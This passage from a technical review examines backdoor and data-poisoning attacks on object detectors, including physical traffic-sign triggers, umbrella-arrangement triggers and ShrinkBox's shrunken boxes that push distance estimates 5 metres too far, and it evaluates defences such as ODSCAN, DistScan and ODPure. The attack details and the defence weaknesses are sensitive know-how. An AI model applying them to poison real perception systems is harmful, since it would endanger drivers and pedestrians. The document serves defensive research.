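| Morph: sign vanished | 15.2% | 7.7% | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| BadDet+: sign vanished | 59.6% | 62.0% | 85.2% | 65.6% |

These results only partly support the claim that pasted triggers fail in the real world. BadDet trains on pasted squares, and it still made all four detectors report the false class on about 80% or more of the physical signs. However, FCOS and Faster R-CNN usually reported the correct class as well.

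Existence poisoning lost more of its effectiveness with physical triggers. Deleting boxes made FCOS miss 59% of signs with pasted triggers, but only 15% of those with physical triggers. For DINO, the rate fell from 94% to 70%. Even BadDet+, which lets the attacker control training, dropped from 93–98% to 60–85%. When BadDet+ was used to change the class, detectors still reported the true class for 19–44% of signs with physical triggers, compared with 2–8% of those with pasted triggers.

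Morph's false-class rate, by contrast, was higher on physical signs than on pasted triggers with every detector, rising from 60% to 77% with FCOS, for example. This suggests that its method helps with real triggers, although BadDet still had a higher rate on the physical signs. Morph's weak results for disappearance are less conclusive, because Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt the attack to hide any kind of sign, and the attack needs scenes with empty space for the extra objects.

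Other researchers have built triggers that an attacker could switch on and off. For *LaserGuider* (2024), researchers pasted a trigger onto traffic signs in 5% of the training images and changed the class labels. They then photographed real signs with a laser spot on them from 5 to 30 metres away. *FIGhost* (2025) describes an attack on YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN that uses fluorescent ink on the signs and an ultraviolet lamp. Such a trigger would be hard to find by inspecting the sign later.

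Detection models that use thermal cameras have the same weakness. Yin et al. (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, used temperature as the trigger and tested the attack with a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot. The attack's success rate reached 98.4%.

### Changing size, angle and arrangement

A trigger appears smaller in an image when it is farther away. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a trigger fixed at 50 by 50 pixels in the top-left corner of the image. A trigger of that size made DETR give 87% of objects the false class. The rate fell below 10% when the trigger was 10 by 10 pixels, as if it were five times as far away.

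Moving the trigger also made the attack less effective. Across six attack goals, a conventional attack succeeded 94% of the time when the trigger was in its training position, but 21% of the time on average when it was placed at a grid of positions across the image.

Liu and colleagues' own attack, DETOUR, varies the trigger during training. They photographed a mug from several angles and added these pictures to COCO images at random sizes and positions. The average over the whole grid then rose to 91% for a 50-pixel mug and 87% for a 70-pixel one. The main comparison has no mug smaller than 50 pixels, so these results don't establish whether DETOUR works when the mug is farther away.

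DETOUR uses a real mug, but its test images are digital composites, not camera footage of the mug in a scene. The attacker also fully controls training and poisons 30% of the training images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. The comparison covers one detector, DETR.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem of small patterns by using an arrangement of two ordinary objects as the trigger. In CIS-BA, the trigger is a person under an umbrella, defined only by their bounding boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides must lie within the umbrella's width. The attacker changes only the annotations, either deleting the person's box or relabelling it as a stop sign.

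The test used nine phone videos with 17,100 frames. In six of them, the light, viewing angle and distance (up to 17 metres) varied, and YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 made the intended error in 99 to 100% of frames on average. In the other three, the umbrella's position also changed, and the averages were 95 to 98%. The umbrella is much larger than a logo and looks similar from every side, which probably explains why the attack still worked when people had their backs to the camera.

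Because the definition is loose, the backdoor sometimes failed or activated by mistake when the umbrella was close to the definition's limits. In one video, YOLOv8 classified the person as a stop sign in 11% of the frames that didn't meet the definition. The three videos with changing positions showed only two people and two umbrellas.

The larger problem for the attacker is that the backdoor affects everyone with an umbrella. On the ordinary COCO test images, mAP fell by less than one point, but a developer who tried the detector on a rainy street would see it miss people. *Phantom*, which also uses object arrangements, reports success in physical environments.

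### A distance estimate that reads 5 metres too far

A detector that finds and correctly labels every car can still cause errors in the software that uses its boxes if those boxes are wrong. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ShrinkBox* on the components of a driver-assistance system that uses only a camera to warn of collisions. Such systems cost much less than those with radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A YOLO detector finds the cars, and DECADE, a small neural network, estimates the distance to each one from features of its box such as height and width.

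The attack relies on the fact that distant cars look smaller. Shahzad and colleagues relate the distance d to the height h of the box by

d = k/h + c

and fit k and c to the KITTI driving dataset. To falsify an annotation, they estimate the distance from the correct height, add 5 metres, solve the formula for the height that matches the new distance, and shrink the width by the same percentage.

Suppose k is 1,200 and c is zero. A box 60 pixels tall then corresponds to a distance of 20 metres. To make the object seem 25 metres away, the attacker reduces the box's height and width by 20%, which makes it 48 pixels tall. The table repeats this calculation for other distances, assuming the smaller box keeps the same centre.

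| Real distance | Sides of the false box, as a share of the correct sides | IoU with the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 20 m | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 40 m | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 60 m | 0.92 | 0.85 |

At most distances, a detection that reproduces the false box would still count as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. The change is easiest to see on nearby cars, where a wrong distance is also most dangerous.

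The trigger is a picture of a Poké Ball, a ball from the Pokémon games, placed in the centre of the car and scaled to 40% of the height of the bounding box. On a real car 1.5 metres tall, it would be 60 centimetres across. Shahzad and colleagues pasted the picture digitally into real road images and did not film a car with the picture on it. The attacker needs to control only the images and annotations. A reviewer might well miss boxes that are slightly too small, as the paper argues, but would be unlikely to miss hundreds of Poké Balls.

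The experiments covered six detectors, three sizes each of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, at nine poisoning rates. Each rate is a percentage of the 14,800 training cars that were between 10 and 60 metres away and sufficiently visible. A rate of 4% is therefore 592 cars, or 1.7% of all annotated objects. In the test, all 1,701 suitable cars in 782 validation images carried the trigger.

The attack counts as successful if the predicted height is closer to the false height than to the correct one. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the success rates for the tiny, small and medium versions of YOLOv9 were 82, 88 and 92%. The medium version reached 96% at a poisoning rate of 4%. Larger models learned the backdoor more easily. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate was 87% for the medium YOLOv10 and 31% for the smallest.

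These rates may be too high for nearby cars. Shahzad and colleagues count only predictions that have an IoU of at least 0.6 with the false box. By the formula above, the correct box has an IoU below 0.6 with the false box for cars closer than about 17 metres. If the detector ignores the trigger and draws the correct box around such a car, the car is left out of the calculation instead of being counted as a failed attack.

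The distance error is a better measure, because it compares DECADE's estimates with the real distances. With unpoisoned detectors, the average error was 1.6 to 1.7 metres, and it stayed near that level when a poisoned detector saw cars without the trigger. With the trigger, the results were:

- 2.56 metres for the smallest YOLOv10 and 3.63 metres for the smallest YOLOv9, at a poisoning rate of 1%
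- about 5 metres for all six detectors at rates of 10 to 20%
- 5.51 metres for the medium YOLOv9 at a rate of 50%, the highest error

The paper's abstract reports a 96% success rate at a 4% poisoning rate, together with a threefold increase in error. The largest increase, from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, occurred in the model with half of the eligible cars poisoned.

*ShrinkBox* also fills a gap left by *Phantom*. Its false boxes worked without any change to the training loss, and they worked on YOLOv10, which doesn't use non-maximum suppression.

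Shahzad and colleagues argue that the attack could delay or prevent collision warnings, since 5 metres is more than the length of an average car. They inferred this without testing a warning system. A rough calculation supports the claim about delays. If a system warns when the estimated distance drops below 20 metres, overestimating the distance by 5 metres postpones the warning until the car ahead is 15 metres away. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the delay is 0.36 seconds. A constant error of 5 metres would prevent the warning completely only if the system normally waited until the other car was within 5 metres.

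The claim that the attack doesn't show up in accuracy scores also needs qualifying. Shahzad and colleagues scored detections on triggered images against the false boxes, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, the three YOLOv9 models' AP for cars was still 7 to 15 points lower on those images than on ordinary ones. The gap nearly disappeared at poisoning rates of 10 to 20%. A developer without triggered test images couldn't measure this gap.

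### Other sensors and the rest of the vehicle

A car with radar or LiDAR measures distance directly, so it could detect that the camera's estimate is 5 metres too long. But many vehicles also use a neural network to detect objects in LiDAR data, and an attacker can poison that network. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, added a cluster of 250 points to some of the cars in the training data and left every annotation correct. The detector learned to associate the cluster with cars, and then classified pedestrians and cyclists with the same cluster added as cars. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, this worked 73% of the time on PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector. The attacker controls only the data, but needs a substitute detector to design the cluster. Parsons and Li simulated the attack on public driving datasets and call it an open question whether a physical object could produce the same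 points. Most earlier LiDAR attacks falsified annotations to make objects disappear or to change their boxes, and Parsons and Li report that one of those attacks also worked with physical objects.

None of these studies put a poisoned detector into a commercial vehicle with its full set of sensors, or measured whether the vehicle braked. Doan and colleagues came closest by using recordings from moving cars, but recordings can't show how a vehicle would have reacted. An attacker might have to fool the camera and the LiDAR at once with one object, which these experiments didn't test.

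The software between the detector and the brakes could also weaken an attack. Driving systems usually track objects from frame to frame, so one detection can keep a person on record for a while. In Ma and colleagues' 12-second corridor video, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 98.1% of 720 frames and detected them in about 14. Those detections might be enough for a tracker, depending on how they are spread across the video, which the per-frame success rate doesn't show. For class labels, a tracker might use the class that appears most often, or a digital map might contradict a false speed limit.

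A surveillance system that raises an alarm when a camera detects a person may have none of these safeguards. The T-shirt tests come close to a full test of such a system, at least for people facing the camera within 10 metres.

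## Tests of methods for finding poisoned data and poisoned detectors

Many systems have no tracker or map to catch a poisoned detector's errors, so developers also need ways to find the poisoning itself. With centralised training, they can check the annotated images before training, the detector before deployment, and each new image while the detector is in use. (A federated server doesn't receive the training images, so STDLens inspects model updates instead.) Most of these defences target backdoors. Class-wide poisoning has no trigger to find, but an ordinary accuracy test can reveal it if the test annotations are correct.

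### Ranking annotations by their loss

A detector's loss tends to be high where an annotation is wrong, so a reviewer can check the annotations with the highest losses first. Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues developed this idea for two-stage detectors in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*. Their method needs the images, their annotations and a trained detector. For each predicted box, it adds up the classification and box losses of both stages. It also passes every annotated box to the second stage, so an annotation gets a score even if the detector finds nothing there.

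Each kind of error raises a different part of the sum:

- If an annotation is missing, the first stage is confident that there is an object, but the loss counts it as background.
- A false annotation on empty background raises the classification loss in both stages.
- A wrong class name raises only the second stage's classification loss.
- A misplaced box raises the box loss.

Schubert and colleagues falsified 20% of the annotations in a set of street scenes (BDD100K) and a set of letters pasted into COCO photographs. The four kinds of error were equally common, and the misplaced boxes had an IoU of 0.4 to 0.7 with the correct ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random error above a random non-error, so 0.5 is chance. On the street scenes, AUROC was 0.96 for both detectors they tried when they trained them on the original annotations. The F1 scores, which combine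 precision and recall, were 0.57 and 0.55 at the best threshold.

A developer with a poisoned dataset may have only the false annotations to train on. AUROC was then still 0.92 and 0.93, but F1 fell to 0.36 and 0.28. An older method that compares class probabilities, and can't find missing annotations, did almost as well, with F1 of 0.35 and 0.28. On the pasted letters, which are much easier to detect, F1 stayed above 0.90.

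The method also found real errors. Schubert and colleagues reviewed the 200 highest-ranked candidates in each dataset and confirmed 96 errors in KITTI, 50 in COCO and 23 in PASCAL VOC. Seventeen of the errors in KITTI and 17 in COCO were misplaced boxes. When they looked only at candidates away from any annotated box, they found 125 missing annotations in COCO and 175 in PASCAL VOC.

None of these errors came from an attacker, and that matters a good deal. The paper proves that, if the detector has learned the label frequencies well, correct class labels have a lower loss than false ones as long as the share of false labels stays somewhat below (C − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes. For 80 classes the limit is almost 99%. But the proof assumes that the false labels are spread evenly over all the wrong classes. If an attacker always uses the same target class, only two classes compete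 and the limit drops to 50%. The table gives the losses when a share of the "person" labels says "potted plant" and the detector has learned exactly those frequencies:

| Share of "person" labels changed | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a false label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.11 |

At 90%, the correct labels rise to the top of the list of suspected mistakes. This might still alert a reviewer, who would see obvious pedestrians listed there because the detector predicts potted plants. At 100%, the list gives no such warning. Noise-tolerant training has the same weakness.

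A learned backdoor goes unnoticed in the same way, because the detector has a low loss on objects that carry the trigger. A detector trained on someone else's annotations should avoid both problems, because it would still predict a person where the poisoned dataset has a potted plant label or no label.

### Looking for patches in the training images

Liezenga and colleagues' method, AutoDetect, ignores the annotations and looks for pasted triggers. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on COCO reconstructs ordinary scenes better than unusual patterns. AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error in every 25 by 25 pixel window of a 320 by 320 image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high compared with those in windows from clean images. The defender doesn't need a detector but does need some clean images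 from the same field. For a small dataset of civilian and military vehicles, 99 were enough.

In the test, every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch blended in at a random place. AUROC was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on PASCAL VOC and 0.941 on the vehicle dataset. Three methods from industrial inspection, where normal images look alike, scored about 0.5 on COCO.

Real datasets contain far fewer poisoned images than that. On PASCAL VOC, AutoDetect classified 95% of the images correctly. Suppose it misses 5% of poisoned images and flags 5% of clean ones, and an attacker has put a patch on 1% of COCO's 118,000 training images. It would flag about 1,120 poisoned images and 5,840 clean ones, so someone would have to look through about 7,000 images instead of 118,000.

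Small patches are hard to find. AUROC fell to 0.53 for patches of 15 pixels and 0.50 for patches of 10. Shrinking the window to 10 pixels raised the AUROC for 10-pixel patches only to 0.63. BadDet's object generation attack needed a trigger of only 9 by 9 pixels, though its images were not exactly the same size as the ones in this test. Of the different kinds of patch, a chessboard was the easiest to find and a picture of a banana the hardest.

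Liezenga and colleagues present this as a test against BadDet's global misclassification attack. But AutoDetect never reads the class labels, so the results should hold equally for a patch that comes with deleted annotations or false boxes. For the same reason, it can't find attacks that change only annotations, such as class-wide poisoning and the umbrella backdoor in *CIS-BA*. Liezenga and colleagues also leave removing the flagged images and training on the rest to future work, so it is unclear how much the defence protects a detector in practice.

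### Scoring each class on trusted annotations

A developer can check for class-wide poisoning by testing the finished detector on correctly annotated images and measuring its accuracy on each class separately. This needs no access to the training data or the weights. In Chow and colleagues' federated experiments on PASCAL VOC, such a test would have shown the AP for "person" falling by 7 to 34 points.

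The test set has to be large enough to measure those drops. If a detector finds 80% of 100 test pedestrians, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, roughly the size of the smallest drop. With 400 pedestrians, it is about 4 points. For COCO's 80 classes, 400 objects per class would be 32,000 annotations. Checking them at ten seconds each would take about 90 hours, compared with 2,200 for the whole training set.

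The developer also needs to know what score to expect. An AP of 38 for "person" could result from poisoning, or from the people in the images being small and far away. An earlier version of the detector, or one trained on another supplier's annotations, would give a baseline.

Box poisoning needs a stricter test than the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, because boxes that are consistently a little too small still meet that threshold. The average difference between predicted and correct widths would show that the boxes are too small.

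The test annotations must also come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise a detector can score well by reproducing the attacker's errors, as detectors trained on KITTI probably did by reproducing the accidental omissions in its annotations.

A poorly made backdoor can also show up in this test. When Liezenga and colleagues tried the global misclassification attack on their vehicle dataset, the highest success rate was 52%, with 40% of the images poisoned. At that poisoning rate, the detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94 to 72. The detector also often gave vehicles the false class in images without a patch, at a rate similar to or higher than in images with one, so the attack had largely become ordinary class-label poisoning. Finding a better-made backdoor requires other methods, such as searching for the trigger.

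### Searching a finished detector for a trigger

ODSCAN, by Cheng and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the detector itself. The defender needs the detector's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. The search has three steps:

1. The program puts random patches on or near objects and records which false classes gain the most. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of victim and target class. "Background" counts as a class, so the pairs include objects that disappear and objects that appear from nowhere.
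2. For each pair, it adjusts a patch's pixels and outline until nearby candidate boxes switch to the target class. At first it works on all of these boxes, then mostly on the ones that have begun to switch.
3. It reports a backdoor if the finished patch works on at least 60% of the images, with a confidence of at least 0.8.

The confidence condition is there because some patches also fool clean detectors more than half of the time, but usually with lower confidence.

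Similar searches exist for image classifiers, where the program only has to find a patch that changes an image's single label. In a detector, it also has to work out which object the trigger affects and where the resulting box will be, and a 300 by 300 pixel image has about two billion possible boxes. Cheng and colleagues adapted four classifier methods and ran them on up to 265 detectors, about half of which had backdoors. The methods were right 56 to 62% of the time, even with the best threshold for each, and three of them took about 50 hours per detector. ODSCAN was right 94.7% of the time and took seven minutes on average.

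| Effect of the trigger | Backdoored detectors found |
|---|---|
| Object gets a false class | 50 of 52 |
| Object disappears | 44 of 47 |
| False object appears | 14 of 16 |
| Box moves | 15 of 15 |

With only 15 detectors in the last row, the true rate could still be as low as about 80%.

The detectors came from TrojAI, a competition in finding backdoors organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. On the competition's test server, ODSCAN reached an AUROC of 0.926 in the round with all four effects, and the runner-up reached 0.763. In an easier round with two effects, ODSCAN came second with 0.951. This is stronger evidence than most defences here have, because an outside group built the test.

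### Class frequencies before suppression

ODSCAN did much worse when another group tested it. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it on 216 backdoored detectors, and it flagged none of them. A third of these detectors had BadDet's global misclassification backdoor. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier tests on synthetic images, ODSCAN had flagged 29 of 30 detectors with the same backdoor.

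Wang and colleagues explain that ODSCAN is designed for triggers that act on nearby objects of a particular class, whereas these attacks affect the whole scene. That can't be the full explanation, because ODSCAN's mean AUROC was still only 0.58 in a further set of tests, most of which used BadDet's more local attacks. Wang and colleagues also say that ODSCAN's search is limited to patches of a single colour, but Cheng and colleagues show it recovering a patterned traffic sign, at least when they gave it the target class. A third group would need to test ODSCAN to settle the disagreement.

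Their own method, DistScan, doesn't look for a trigger. It rests on the observation that backdoor training changes how often a detector predicts each class, even on clean images. The change is easiest to see in the raw predictions before non-maximum suppression. The defender needs those predictions, a few hundred clean images or cropped objects, and the number of training annotations in each class, but not the weights. The program compares the two sets of class frequencies with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

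JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

The divergence is zero when the class frequencies in the training annotations and the detector's raw predictions are identical. Suppose that 60% of the training annotations are people, 30% cars and 10% potted plants. If the raw predictions are 40% people, 20% cars and 40% potted plants, the divergence is 0.063. A divergence above a set threshold is treated as a sign of a backdoor.

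The average accuracy was 97% across 288 detectors, a quarter of them clean. The attacks were global misclassification and two from *Detector Collapse*, one that makes the detector miss objects and one that makes it report many false ones. Further tests added BadDet's other three attacks and two more detector designs, and the mean AUROC on these tests was 0.87.

The 97% is probably too optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same detectors they were testing. They also tried setting it from clean detectors alone. Other settings affect accuracy even more. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, accuracy was 95% when the program ignored predictions with confidence below 0.0005. It fell to 68% when the cutoff was 0.001, and to 69% when the program used randomly chosen whole images instead of cropped objects. A defender with one suspicious detector and no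 labelled collection of detectors to tune on can't know which settings would work.

DistScan is also poorly suited to detecting class-wide poisoning. Its reference counts come from the training annotations, so if an attacker has relabelled half of the people as potted plants, the counts contain the same error as the predictions. DistScan doesn't detect box poisoning, because Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out box position and size.

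### Checking images while the detector is in use

A defence can also examine each image as it arrives. STRIP does this for classifiers by blending other pictures into the input. An ordinary image gets different labels depending on what is blended in, but an image containing a trigger keeps getting the same one. STRIP measures how evenly the predictions spread probability over the classes (their entropy) and treats an unusually low value as a sign of a trigger.

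Chan and colleagues adapted STRIP to Faster R-CNN by averaging the entropy over all the predicted boxes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, STRIP accepted at least 30% of the poisoned images in each of BadDet's four attacks. One likely reason is that if a trigger affects only one object out of ten, the nine normal boxes dominate the average. Another is that STRIP treats low entropy as a sign of poisoning, but a disappearance trigger raises the entropy by weakening the correct class until no class has a high probability.

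Detector Cleanse, Chan and colleagues' replacement, examines each box separately. It blends 100 crops of clean objects into the box, one at a time, and averages the entropy of the resulting class probabilities. If the average for any box is above or below a set range, the program flags the image and reports the box's location. The defender needs the class probabilities for each box and a small number of clean objects, which can come from another dataset.

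A test of Detector Cleanse used 500 clean and 500 poisoned PASCAL VOC images. At the middle of three settings, the method classified 91% of images correctly for object generation attacks, 89% for regional misclassification, 87% for disappearance and 83% for global misclassification.

The paper's error rates are probably shares of all 1,000 images, because the accuracy, the rate of accepted poisoned images and the rate of rejected clean images add up to 100% in each complete row. The error rates within the clean and poisoned halves would then be twice as high. On that reading, the widest interval rejects about 5% of clean images and accepts 13% of poisoned ones for generation, 15% for regional misclassification and 18% for disappearance. That is still a clear improvement on STRIP, but a camera that records 30 frames per second would lose one or two clean frames every second.

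*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, which changes the surroundings instead of the object. It blends different backgrounds into the image at low strength and records how much each detected object's score varies. An ordinary object's score depends partly on its surroundings, whereas an object produced by a trigger keeps nearly the same score. Some harmless objects with a plain, striking appearance have equally stable scores and could cause false alarms. Liezenga and colleagues describe a second test in TRACE, which adds new objects of attention to the image. Detections then stay more consistent in clean images than in poisoned ones.

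For the global misclassification attack, TRACE's reported AUROC scores on COCO are 0.92 for YOLO, 0.88 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for DETR. On PASCAL VOC, its score for DETR is only 0.77. AutoDetect's scores are higher, but the two tests aren't equivalent, because TRACE examines a detector's behaviour and AutoDetect examines only the image.

### Cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

A car can't just discard frames that look suspicious, so in *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) try to destroy the trigger while keeping the rest of the image usable. The defender needs no clean data, only the ability to send images to the detector and read its final boxes, classes and scores.

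The program makes 45 damaged copies of the image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A generative image model then repairs each copy, and the detector runs on all 45. For each class, the program groups boxes that lie close together, discards groups with fewer than ten boxes, and keeps the box with the highest confidence from each remaining group. Real objects usually remain detectable after most kinds of damage, but a trigger works after only some.

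Zeng and colleagues tested this on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, each trained on PASCAL VOC and on COCO. The table gives the range of attack success rates over these four combinations.

| Attack | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Chessboard | 88–95% | 2–17% |
| Misclassification | Poké Ball | 91–96% | 20–46% |
| Disappearance | Chessboard | 69–100% | 19–28% |
| Disappearance | Poké Ball | 58–100% | 18–35% |
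| Generation | Chessboard | 65–100% | 0% |
| Generation | Poké Ball | 97–100% | 7–29% |

The defence removes most of the attacks' effect, and mAP stays within about four points of its level on clean images or rises above it. The defence is weakest against attacks that hide objects, which matter most for safety. Roughly a fifth to a third of the objects that a trigger was meant to hide stay hidden. The Poké Ball trigger is harder to remove than the chessboard when the attack adds or relabels objects. Zeng and colleagues chose the Poké Ball because the repair model might mistake it for a real object and restore it.

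Using several kinds of damage seems to be important. The full set cut the success rate of the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 and PASCAL VOC from 96.5% to 20.8%, while the most effective kind of blur alone cut it to 37.4%. ZIP, a similar defence from image classification with a few fixed kinds of damage, stopped misclassification almost as well as ODPure on COCO, but left an mAP of only 30.6, against 52.0 with ODPure. Blur harms detection more than classification because a detector has to find the edges of every object in the scene.

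The method requires 45 repairs and 45 runs of the detector for every image. At 30 frames per second, that is 1,350 of each per second, so the method suits a cloud service that checks single photographs better than a moving car.

### Which defences cover box poisoning

The table lists the kinds of error behind the results above. A dash means that they include none of that kind.

| Defence | What the defender needs | False existence | False class | False box |
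|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss inspection | Images, annotations, a two-stage detector | Accidental | Accidental | Accidental |
| AutoDetect | Images, some of them known to be clean | – | Backdoor | – |
| ODSCAN | Weights, clean images | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| DistScan | Raw predictions, clean images, class counts | Backdoor | Backdoor | – |
| Detector Cleanse | Class probabilities, clean objects | Backdoor | Backdoor | – |
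| TRACE | Scores on altered images | – | Backdoor | – |
| ODPure | Final detections | Backdoor | Backdoor | – |

None of these tests involves an attacker who falsifies all the boxes of a class without a trigger, although box poisoning was the most harmful attack in Chow and colleagues' experiments. The tests of loss inspection used random or accidental errors, and the tests of ODSCAN used 15 detectors in which a trigger moved the box to one side of the object.

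ODSCAN would probably miss a subtler box backdoor such as *ShrinkBox*, which makes cars look farther away by drawing their boxes slightly too small. ODSCAN's search relies on candidate boxes changing class, which happens when a box seems to move well away from the object. When a box only shrinks, the same candidate can keep the class "car" and output different coordinates.

ODPure has a similar weakness. It groups two boxes if one minus their IoU, plus a small term for the distance between their centres, is at most 0.5. A correct box and one with sides 20% shorter have an IoU of 0.64, so ODPure groups them and keeps whichever has the higher confidence. It could therefore keep the false box even if most of the 45 copies gave the correct size.

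AutoDetect might do better against *ShrinkBox*, because the attacker has to paste hundreds of Poké Balls into the training images. If an attack used no trigger, the images would contain nothing to find, and the developer would have to compare the bounding boxes with trusted ones.
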